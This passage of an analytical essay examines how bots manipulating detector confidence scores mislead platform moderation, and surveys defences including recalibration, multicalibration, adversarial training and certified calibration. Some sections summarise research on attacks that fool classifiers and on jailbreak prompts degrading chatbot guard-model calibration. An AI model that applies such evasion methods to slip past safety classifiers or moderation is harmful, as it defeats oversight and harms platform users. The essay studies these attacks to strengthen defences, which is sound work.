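| Routing | No attack | Untargeted attack | Sent to expert 1 | Sent to expert 2 | Sent to the weak expert |
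|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.8% | 17.2% | 54.4% | 45.4% | 13.4% |
| Designed to resist attack | 67.0% | 49.8% | 62.4% | 62.1% | 64.8% |

The attack reduces accuracy entirely by sending cases to the wrong model or expert. Their answers don't change, so checking the accuracy of each one separately would not reveal the problem. The resistant version was about 6 points less accurate on unaltered pictures but performed much better under attack. Standard routing also failed in two other tests. In one, the attack sent cases to the weak expert, which raised the typical error in predicting house prices from 0.17 to 0.41. In the other, an untargeted attack cut a standard object-detection score from 44.4 to 9.7.

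On a platform, the weak expert might be a review team that can't read the language an account uses. But these attacks relied on knowledge of the routing model, which a bot operator would rarely have. The simulated experts also had fixed accuracy, so the experiments leave out the effects of fatigue and backlogs.

### When moderators' decisions train the next detector

In 2020, Facebook said it used reviewers' labels to enforce its rules, train new models and estimate how common violations were. If a manipulated score leads a moderator to label an account wrongly, that label can affect all three.

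Facebook built a system called CLARA (Confidence of Labels and Raters) to deal with reviewers' mistakes. It estimates how reliable each reviewer is and how certain each decision is, and sends a case for another review only when the certainty is too low. This needed up to 20% fewer reviews than a majority vote. CLARA can also count a detector's score as evidence, treating the detector as an "artificial reviewer".

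A simplified calculation shows how a manipulated score could mislead such a system. Suppose a moderator who is right 90% of the time, for bots and humans alike, decides that an account is human. Her decision divides the odds that it is a bot by nine. If the score is 0.60, the odds fall from 1.5 to 0.17, and the system calculates an 86% probability that the account is human. If the score had matched the true probability of 0.87, the odds would have fallen from 6.5 to 0.72, and the system would have calculated only 58%. A platform that asks for a second opinion below 80% would therefore close a case that it would have rechecked with the accurate score.

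CLARA learns how scores are distributed among violating and harmless content, so it can adjust for scores that are consistently too low. But it learns this partly from reviewers' labels, and the adjustment will fall short if the scores have influenced those labels.

In the worst case, moderators' mistakes make a wrong score look correct. Suppose moderators review all 600 accounts, and the displayed score of 0.60 leads them to clear 160 of the 520 bots by mistake. The records will then show 360 bots among 600 accounts, which is exactly 60%. Anyone who checks the detector against these records will conclude that it is perfectly calibrated. I chose the 160 to make the numbers match, but any influence that brings the recorded share of bots closer to the score hides some of the error.

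Second opinions correct this only if the moderators make different mistakes. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to judge real disputes between merchants and customers on a Chinese review platform. Some also saw suggestions labelled "AI" but written by the researchers from real moderators' judgements. People without suggestions tended to favour the merchants in several ways. The suggestions weakened most of these biases but strengthened or introduced a couple of others. Moderators who see the same suggestion, or the same score, can therefore share a bias that a majority vote won't remove.

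Meta has published some evidence of how much its figures depend on reviewers. According to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the estimated share of Instagram views that went to adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributed this apparent rise of about half to better reviewer training and new review procedures, which changed how people labelled the samples. Meta also said that AI would help produce these estimates in future. That could make them more consistent, but they will still leave out any violations that both the measuring system and the enforcement system miss.

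### People who lose their accounts

Meta (2026) reported acting against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. If one in a thousand of the fourth-quarter actions was a mistake, Meta acted against 1.1 million genuine accounts in those three months.

*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a New York Times investigation in which several people described losing accounts in 2026. Camille Hanson and her husband, who teach English online from Portugal, had nearly a million followers when Meta flagged their accounts for deletion, alleging fraud. Meta rejected their appeal a week later and told them they couldn't request another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organization in New York, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material and got them back only after the newspaper intervened.

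Hackers had taken over Rodney's accounts. If they posted the material, the detector may have classified it correctly, and Meta's mistake was blaming Rodney, which better calibration wouldn't have prevented.

*A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026) relays Canadian news reports about Jasmine Ault of Toronto, whose 20-year-old Facebook profile disappeared in September. She said that Meta closed her appeal within minutes and never told her which rule she had broken, but the reports don't establish whether the ban was a mistake. In October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement against Donald Trump. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) links to a Spiegel report that Meta apologized. None of these reports contains evidence that anyone manipulated a detector's score.

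Ordinary faults can also cause wrongful enforcement. According to Meta's report for late 2025, a bug more than doubled false positives for a very brief period. A quarterly average would barely show this. If false positives doubled for three days out of 92, the quarter's total would rise by only about 3%.

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, first ruled on an account ban in June 2026. Its decision, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), upheld the ban because the account had threatened a journalist. The case drew more than 750 eligible public comments, largely from users who did not understand their own bans or thought them wrong. Many said Meta had accused them of posting child exploitation content, and many suspected software had decided even their appeals. People with a grievance are more likely to comment, so the comments don't measure how often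 Meta makes mistakes.

Several mistakes about posts can also add up to an account ban, according to the decision, because Meta gives an account a "strike" for many violations and disables it after a certain number. Instagram has no temporary suspension, and the penalty before permanent disablement is a ban on live broadcasts, which many users never make. The Board called for more intermediate penalties, which would also make a detector's mistakes less harmful.

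### Requiring more confidence before removal

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would try to make fewer mistakes. In a report that May, it estimated that 10–20% of its content removals in December 2024 may have been wrong, excluding actions against large-scale spam attacks. The company said it had since raised the thresholds of its automated systems, switched off some that made too many mistakes, and sometimes required several layers of review before removing content. It said these and other steps had halved mistakes in the United States by the end of March.

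Raising thresholds is a sensible way to protect innocent users, but the halving of mistakes is hard to interpret because Meta also took action on less content in many policy areas. That would reduce the number of mistakes even if the same share of removals were wrong.

A higher threshold also makes it easier for bots to escape automatic suspension. A bot that scores 0.99 must lower its log-odds by about 1.65 to get below a threshold of 0.95, but by only about 0.70 to get below 0.98. More of these bots end up in the review queue, so a platform that raises its thresholds needs more reviewers.

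Meta has instead given AI a larger role. According to Constantin, the company said in March 2026 that AI would judge more accounts and handle appeals, and it later laid off thousands of employees, including some who did this work. Meta's spokesman said the new tools made 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and caught 10% more violations. He said older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. Even if the new tools are better on average, an appeal offers little protection if the software deciding it relies on the same score that led to the ban.

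Platforms sometimes publish the share of appeals that succeed, which differs from the share of suspensions that were wrong. Suppose that, among the accounts the platform in the example suspends automatically, half of the innocent owners and a fifth of the bot operators appeal, and moderators decide every appeal correctly. Before the manipulation, 20 of 172 appeals succeed, or 12%. Afterwards, 20 of 92 succeed, or 22%. The success rate nearly doubles even though the platform has suspended the same 40 innocent accounts.

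### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which sets minimum standards for suspensions and appeals, requires platforms to give account holders a statement of reasons no later than the start of a suspension. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the rule involved and any use of automation, but it need not include the detector's score or threshold. Platforms don't have to provide a statement for deceptive, high-volume commercial content. If a detector mistakes a genuine business for a spammer, the platform could therefore suspend the account without explanation, even though the exemption wouldn't legally apply.

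Users then have at least six months to complain for free. Under Article 20, qualified staff must supervise the decisions on complaints, and platforms may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". Verfassungsblog (2024), a site on constitutional law, points out that this wording seems to allow staff to supervise the process without examining every complaint. On that reading, a platform could comply while software does most of the reviewing. Small companies are mostly exempt from Article 20.

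A user who loses can take the dispute to a certified outside body, usually for free or a nominal fee. That body normally has 90 days to decide, but its decision isn't binding. To stop people from flooding the system, the Act also requires platforms, after a warning, to suspend the handling of complaints from those who frequently submit clearly unfounded ones.

Under Article 15, platforms must report the number of complaints, the decisions on them, the median time taken and the number of reversals. They must also report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. These reports are due at least once a year, or every six months for the largest platforms.

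The Digital Services Act doesn't define accuracy. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, warn that platforms could choose whichever measure makes them look best. A high share of correct labels means little when violations are rare. If 5% of accounts are bots, a detector that labels every account human is 95% accurate but catches no bots. Wei and colleagues argue that platforms should report both precision and recall, where recall is the share of all violations that the system catches.

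Measuring recall takes a lot of work because someone has to look for violations in content the platform left alone. Wei and colleagues suggest using a classifier to divide content into groups by score, then labelling a random sample from each. If bots disguise themselves well enough to land in the low-scoring groups, the estimate stays correct on average but becomes less precise, because the few bots found in a small sample then represent a great many others.

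### Whether a published figure would reveal miscalibration

Meta's error rate looks much lower when measured against all content than against removed content. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) introduced worldwide figures for enforcement precision, the share of removals that were correct. As Social Media Today quotes them, Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram that quarter, while precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Nearly one in ten removals on Facebook could therefore have been wrong. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026.

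Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people label samples of the content Meta acted on, and that sometimes two people label the same item and a third settles disagreements. The resulting precision measure covers decisions by both software and reviewers. It counts pieces of content, so it doesn't directly show how many account suspensions were wrong.

A similar figure for the example would combine automatic suspensions with those by moderators, who are again always right.

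| | Accounts suspended | Innocent among them | Published precision | ECE of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original accounts | 920 | 40 | 95.7% | 0 |
| 400 bots lowered, all 600 cases reviewed | 920 | 40 | 95.7% | 0.18 |
| 400 bots lowered, 200 cases reviewed | 573 | 40 | 93.0% | 0.18 |
| 80 innocent accounts raised | 1,000 | 120 | 88.0% | 0.12 |

If there are enough moderators, only their workload increases when the 400 bots lower their scores. The published figure stays the same because the moderators catch every bot that the software no longer suspends. The figure falls when innocent accounts get higher scores, but readers couldn't tell whether an attack, a bug or a policy change caused the drop.

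An average can also hide a badly treated group. If precision is 95% for nine-tenths of removals and 55% for the rest, perhaps those in one language, overall precision is 91%, the same as Facebook's.

To reveal miscalibration, a platform would have to report the average score in each score range and the share of accounts in that range that broke the rules. That share would have to come from random samples, labelled by people who couldn't see the scores. In the example, the review band would show an average score of 0.60 and a violation rate of 87%. Publishing this in detail could help bot operators work out the thresholds, so a platform might prefer to give the full table to a regulator or an independent auditor.

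## Whether recalibration, robust training or guarantees restore the scores

A platform that audits its review band after 400 bots have lowered their scores will find that 87% of the accounts scored 0.60 are bots. The obvious repair is to adjust the scores to match the audit. The platform can also try to prevent the damage by training the detector on manipulated examples or by proving a limit on how far manipulation can move a score.

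### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is a common way to recalibrate a classifier. In a two-class detector, it divides the log-odds of the score $s$ by a single number, the temperature $T$, to give a new score $q$:

$$
\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac1T\,\ln\frac{s}{1-s}
$$

A temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, which suits an overconfident detector, while a temperature below 1 pushes scores towards 0 and 1. Engineers choose the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on a set of labelled accounts. No score crosses 0.5, so every account keeps its label.

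After the attack, the detector is overconfident at 0.95, where 90% of accounts are bots, and underconfident at 0.60. Correcting the scores takes a temperature of 1.34 for the higher-scoring group and 0.22 for the lower-scoring one. The best single temperature for all 1,000 flagged accounts is about 0.97, which changes the scores to 0.954 and 0.603 and leaves the ECE at 0.18. Temperature scaling therefore barely improves calibration here, even if the platform has a correct label for every account.

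Platt scaling, which Botometer used, can shift the scores as well as stretch them, so it can fit both groups exactly. It maps 0.95 to 0.90 and 0.60 to 0.867, which returns the ECE to 0.

### What a correction can't change if it keeps the order

| | Original | After the attack | After the attack, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
| AUC | 0.765 | 0.538 | 0.538 |
| Accounts suspended automatically | 800 | 400 | 0 |
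| Innocent accounts among them | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Accounts sent to moderators | 200 | 600 | 1,000 |

The recalibrated scores are accurate, but none reaches the action threshold of 0.95, so all 1,000 accounts go to moderators. The platform could lower the threshold to 0.90, but it would suspend the same 400 accounts as before recalibration, including the 40 innocent ones. If a correction keeps the order of the scores, the platform can only choose a different cut-off in the same ranking. In the example, it can suspend no accounts, 400 accounts (10% innocent) or all 1,000 (12% innocent).

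Recalibration can still be worthwhile. Suppose again that a wrongful suspension is 19 times as bad as a missed bot and that moderators can review 200 accounts a day without making mistakes. With the uncorrected scores, the platform wrongly suspends 40 people and misses 347 bots, which is as bad as missing 1,107 bots. With the corrected scores, it suspends nobody automatically. Its moderators find 180 bots among 200 accounts scored 0.90, and the platform misses the other 700. The total harm is lower because the platform no longer makes suspensions that are too risky by its own standards, but it removes only 180 bots a day instead of 533.

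Some attacks require a correction that changes the order in which scores rank accounts. When 80 bots and 80 innocent accounts swap scores, all the accounts at 0.60 are bots, compared with 85% of those at 0.95. Histogram binning, which replaces each range of scores with the share of bots found there, would map 0.60 to 1.00 and 0.95 to 0.85. The AUC would rise from 0.386 to 0.614, and the platform could safely suspend the 200 accounts that had scored 0.60. A correction that preserved the order could at best give every account the same score, 0.88.

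Rabanser concluded that calibration alone can't fix ranking errors. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) give the argument in more detail in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* They compare a classifier with an ideal one that accepts all its correct predictions before any of its wrong ones. If the classifier's overall accuracy is $a$, the ideal accuracy at coverage $c$ is 1 when $c\le a$ and $a/c$ when $c>a$. The "selective classification gap" is the difference between this ideal and the classifier's actual accuracy at the same coverage.

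At a coverage of 0.80, the original detector in the example is 95% accurate on flagged accounts, so its gap is 0.05. To reach the same coverage after the attack, the platform would have to accept the 400 accounts in the upper group and 400 random ones from the lower group. Accuracy would then be 88.3% and the gap 0.117. Recalibration that keeps the accounts in the same order can't reduce this gap, because the same accounts remain at the top.

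Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap to five sources: inherently ambiguous cases, a model that is too simple, errors in ranking, too little data, and practical problems such as a change in the population. In their experiments on synthetic data, images and text, temperature scaling improved calibration but not ranking. Only methods that used more information about each case improved the order in a meaningful way. (With more than two classes, temperature scaling can sometimes change the order, because confidence then depends on several raw outputs.)

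### Recalibrating chatbot filters

Liu and colleagues found that the guard models they tested were poorly calibrated both on ordinary prompts and under jailbreaks. They tried to correct this with temperature scaling, choosing each temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that includes harmless requests worded like harmful ones. WildGuard's average ECE across seven prompt sets fell only from 0.144 to 0.140.

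On one of the seven sets, recalibration worked better with labelled examples from the same source as the test prompts. A temperature chosen on 100 such examples lowered Llama-Guard3's ECE from 0.205 to 0.164, while the XSTest temperature lowered it only to 0.204. A platform should therefore recalibrate on newly labelled accounts like the ones it now has to judge, though most of the error remained in this case.

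Contextual calibration needs no labels. It gives the model a blank prompt, treats any preference for one answer as bias, and divides that preference out of later predictions. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by about 200 for every prompt. This raises a 1% probability of being unsafe to 67%.

| Set of prompts | Share that are harmful | WildGuard's ECE | ECE after contextual calibration |
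|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 100% | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100% | 0.044 | 0.002 |
| Aegis | 65% | 0.120 | 0.265 |
| XSTest | 44% | 0.050 | 0.255 |
| WildGuardMix | 44% | 0.197 | 0.186 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 31% | 0.338 | 0.587 |
| ToxicChat | 13% | 0.198 | 0.390 |

The method looks almost perfect on the first two sets because it pushes WildGuard towards labelling everything harmful. Over all seven sets, WildGuard's average ECE rose to 0.241. The other five models improved on average, but by at most 0.029.

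On the jailbreak prompts, contextual calibration reduced WildGuard's ECE from 0.349 to 0.262, which left about three-quarters of the error, while temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.343. Because the jailbreaks disguise harmful requests, a method that raises every score has an advantage on these prompts.

A third method, batch calibration, estimates a model's bias from its average prediction on a large batch of unlabelled cases. It raised WildGuard's ECE on HarmBench from 0.063 to 0.306, probably because the prompts were all harmful and the method treated the resulting average as bias. The same error would be dangerous in a bot detector, because a sudden wave of bots would raise the average score and the method would then lower every account's score.

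### Correcting scores within groups

Multicalibration can repair some of the ranking because it looks at more than the score. It requires the scores to be right within each of many groups:

$$
P(\text{bot}\mid \text{score}=s,\ \text{account in group } g)=s\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } g
$$

Suppose the 400 bots lowered their scores by changing whom they follow, and 20 of the other 200 accounts at 0.60 also changed their follow lists recently. If 12 of those 20 are bots, then 412 of the 420 accounts with recent changes are bots, or 98%. Of the remaining 180 accounts at 0.60, 108 are bots, or 60%. A multicalibrated detector would give these two groups scores of 0.98 and 0.60, and would lower the score of the accounts at 0.95 to 0.90.

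The AUC would then be 0.80, higher than before the attack. The platform would automatically suspend 420 accounts and send 580 to moderators. Eight of the suspended accounts would belong to innocent people, who would lose them partly because of when they changed whom they follow.

Meta's MCGrad searches for groups like these automatically, but the company's published results don't show how well it works when a detector is under attack.

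An attack makes multicalibration harder because the platform needs enough recent labels within each group, and a small group may have only a handful. Bot operators can also change the behaviour that identifies them. If next month's bots rewrite their posts instead of altering their follow lists, a correction based on follow lists will miss them. Features of an account's neighbours are a better basis for groups because operators have less control over them.

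### Defences designed for attacks on confidence

Obadinma and colleagues proposed two defences against their own attacks. *Compression scaling* assumes that an accurate classifier should usually be confident, so low confidence is a likely sign of attack. The method divides the confidence scale into ranges and moves each into a higher, narrower range. *Calibration attack adversarial training* (CAAT) trains the classifier on pictures that the white-box attacks have altered to make it over- or underconfident.

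The table compares these with some existing methods on ResNet-50, using CIFAR-100 and the maximum miscalibration attack. Splines are a flexible way to fit a recalibration curve. AAA adjusts a model's outputs to mislead attackers who query it.

| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before the attack | ECE after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.643 |
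| Splines | 87.6% | 0.020 | 0.681 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 79.0% | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| CAAT | 84.2% | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| AAA | 88.0% | 0.038 | 0.225 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 | 0.218 |

Splines gave the best calibration before the attack and the worst after it. A platform that chose its method by testing on unmanipulated accounts could therefore pick the one that performs worst under attack.

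Compression scaling had the lowest ECE after the attack, but it didn't make the confidences useful. Reporting a confidence of 1.00 for every picture would give an ECE of only 0.12, because 88% of the labels are right. On the other two sets of pictures, doing this would give a lower ECE than compression scaling. Compression scaling also keeps the order of the confidences, so mistakes that the attack has moved to the highest ranks stay there.

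Compression scaling would be particularly risky for an account detector. In the original example, before any attack, 40% of the accounts scored 0.60 are innocent. If compression scaling raised that score to 0.95 or more, the platform would suspend the 80 innocent account holders without review. A low score may be a sign of manipulation, but often the evidence about the account is ambiguous.

CAAT preserved more accuracy than ordinary adversarial training but gave less protection. One possible reason is that it was trained on white-box attacks, which did less damage in this study than the black-box attacks used in the test.

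### Robust training makes a detector more cautious

Ordinary adversarial training gives a model inputs altered to change its predicted labels, along with the correct labels. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, argue that this also protects confidence scores, so special defences are unnecessary. In a two-class model, confidence is lowest at the decision boundary, and training that makes inputs harder to push across the boundary also makes them harder to push close to it. The training also lowers the model's initial confidence, so an overconfidence attack has to raise it by more.

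They derive the loss of confidence for an idealised two-class model. Let $z$ be the true probability that an account is a bot and $\beta$ the amount by which an attacker can move the score. Adversarial training then settles on the score

$$
\alpha=z-\beta\,(2z-1)
$$

If an attacker can move scores by 0.10, an account that is 95% likely to be a bot gets a score of 0.86. Even an account that is certain to be a bot scores only 0.90, so a platform that automatically suspends accounts at 0.95 or above would never suspend any.

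Recalibration could reverse this effect by spreading the scores back out, but it would also let an attacker move them further. In this example, recalibration multiplies differences between scores by 1.25, so an attacker who could move a score by 0.10 could then move it by 0.125. The formula assumes unlimited data and training that reaches a perfect balance, and Ledda and colleagues present it as a guide rather than a complete theory.

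Their experiments broadly support the prediction of underconfidence. They tested 23 image classifiers with adversarial training and measured the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with positive values meaning underconfidence. Before any attack, 21 of the 23 were underconfident. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first for robustness was 93% accurate but had a gap of 0.27. Attacks moved the gap to between 0.19 and 0.34, a modest effect, but the confidences were badly wrong even before the attacks. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet started with a gap of only 0.06, and attacks could move it to −0.20 or 0.20.

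Ledda and colleagues rank the models by how far an attacker can change their uncertainty. This measure favours models whose uncertainty is always high, and one that always output 50–50 would get a perfect score. The second-ranked CIFAR-10 model had the largest gap of any model before an attack, at 0.39. They mark the top-ranked model's result as unreliable, because its design can make gradient-based attacks fail even if other attacks would succeed.

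Some models also became poor at recognising unfamiliar inputs. One model's AUC for separating familiar kinds of pictures from new but similar kinds fell from 0.84 to 0.35 after an attack that raised the model's confidence in the new ones. For a platform, the equivalent would be a new type of bot that the detector confidently mistakes for a familiar type of account.

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. Obadinma and colleagues' ResNet-50 lost 9 points. The three ResNet-50s that Ledda and colleagues tested on ImageNet were 56% to 64% accurate, compared with 76% for the ordinary ResNet-50 that Galil and El-Yaniv attacked. All 23 models in Ledda and colleagues' study had adversarial training, so the results don't show how much protection it added.

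### Training a model to keep its evidence stable

A classifier that resists attacks on its labels may still rank its predictions poorly by confidence. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, compared six forms of adversarial training and found that several improved accuracy under attack but made this ranking worse. Three strong methods could accept only 18–26% of attacked pictures if no more than 5% of those accepted were to be wrong.

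Sournac and colleagues designed an alternative, *evidential adversarial training* (EV-AT). For each class $c$, the network produces an amount of evidence $e_c$, which is never negative. The probability of the class is

$$
\bar\pi_c=\frac{e_c+1}{\sum_j (e_j+1)}
$$

A two-class detector with no evidence would give each class a probability of 0.5. With 18 units of evidence for "bot" and none for "human", it would give "bot" a probability of 19/20, or 0.95. During training, a simulated attacker looks for the small change to a picture that alters the evidence most, and the network learns to keep the evidence stable. When the researchers removed this part of the training, average accuracy on clean and attacked pictures fell from 72% to 20%.

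The study's main measure, AUGRC, is the share of all predictions that are both accepted and wrong, averaged over every coverage. It depends on accuracy as well as ranking. If $a$ is accuracy and $e=1-a$ is the error rate,

$$
\mathrm{AUGRC}=\frac{e^2}{2}+a\,e\,(1-\mathrm{AUC})
$$

where the AUC is the probability that a correct prediction has a higher confidence than a wrong one. Solving for the AUC separates the two effects. The table does this for CIFAR-10 with the study's basic training images.

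| Training method | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked | AUC, unaltered | AUC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 85.1% | 51.6% | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| IKL-AT, a recent method | 85.0% | 56.2% | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| EV-AT | 88.2% | 55.4% | 0.86 | 0.97 |

EV-AT was nearly as accurate under attack as IKL-AT and ranked its mistakes better. But it ranked them no better than ordinary adversarial training did, so its advantage over that method came from more accurate labels. That advantage is still useful because IKL-AT's gain in accuracy came with worse ranking, which EV-AT avoids.

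The main test behind the high AUCs under attack used AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that try to change a picture's label. Such an attack can stop as soon as the label changes, so many of the resulting mistakes lie just across the decision boundary and have low confidence. A label-preserving attack would deliberately make mistakes look certain, and these results don't show how well EV-AT would resist one. The comparison also included no ordinarily trained network, so it doesn't show how much EV-AT reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures.

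### Certified calibration

Experiments can show that a defence survived the attacks tested, but a later attack may be stronger. Emde and colleagues instead calculated how bad calibration could get under any attack within a set limit. They call this certified calibration. They also found that training models on examples from their own attacks can improve calibration.

Their method builds on smoothed classifiers, which average their predictions over many noisy copies of an input. A small change to the input hardly alters the mix of noisy copies, which limits how much the average prediction can change. This limit gives each prediction $i$ a lowest possible confidence $l_i$ and a highest possible confidence $u_i$.

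The worst Brier score is then easy to calculate. The attacker does the most damage by giving each correct prediction its lowest confidence and each wrong one its highest:

$$
\text{worst Brier score}=\frac1n\left[\sum_{\text{correct}}(1-l_i)^2+\sum_{\text{wrong}}u_i^2\right]
$$

The worst ECE is harder to find, because changing a prediction's confidence can move it to a different bin, where its error may add to the others or cancel them out. Emde and colleagues treat this as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some choices are discrete, such as which bin a prediction falls into. Their bounds on the ECE are approximate, so they give weaker assurance than the exact formula for the Brier score.

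The bounds are more useful when the confidence ranges are narrower. Suppose a certificate for the original 1,000 accounts guarantees that an attacker can move a score of 0.95 only to between 0.90 and 0.97, and a score of 0.60 only to between 0.50 and 0.70. The worst possible Brier score is then 0.114, not far above the original 0.086. But the worst possible ECE is 0.23, higher than the 0.18 that the 400 bots caused. All 760 bots at 0.95 could also drop to 0.90 and escape automatic suspension without violating the certificate. To protect the suspensions, the platform would need a guarantee that scores can't cross 0.95.

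Smoothing requires many runs of the classifier for each prediction, which would take a lot of computing power on a platform with billions of accounts. When Obadinma and colleagues calculated certified lower bounds on confidence, the bounds were about the same for attacked and original pictures. But the smoothed classifier was less accurate, and they concluded that better defences were still needed.

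A certificate also covers only the kind of change it measures. For images, this is usually a change to the pixels up to a set size. A language model can change almost every word of a bot's post, and a certificate for small numerical changes would not cover that rewrite even if the meaning stayed the same.

Follow links have a similar problem. If a detector records each possible link as 0 or 1, adding or removing one link changes the input by a distance of 1, and changing $k$ links changes it by $\sqrt{k}$. A certificate with a radius of 0.5 would therefore cover no link changes. Covering 20 changes would take a radius of about 4.5. A more suitable certificate might be based on the number of links an operator can change, but new links also alter the features of neighbouring accounts, so the calculation would have to include those changes too.

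Even a certificate for posts and links would cover only limited changes to an existing account. An operator whose bots keep getting suspended can open new accounts. A new account has no earlier version to compare it with, and it may look nothing like the accounts the platform used to calculate the guarantee.
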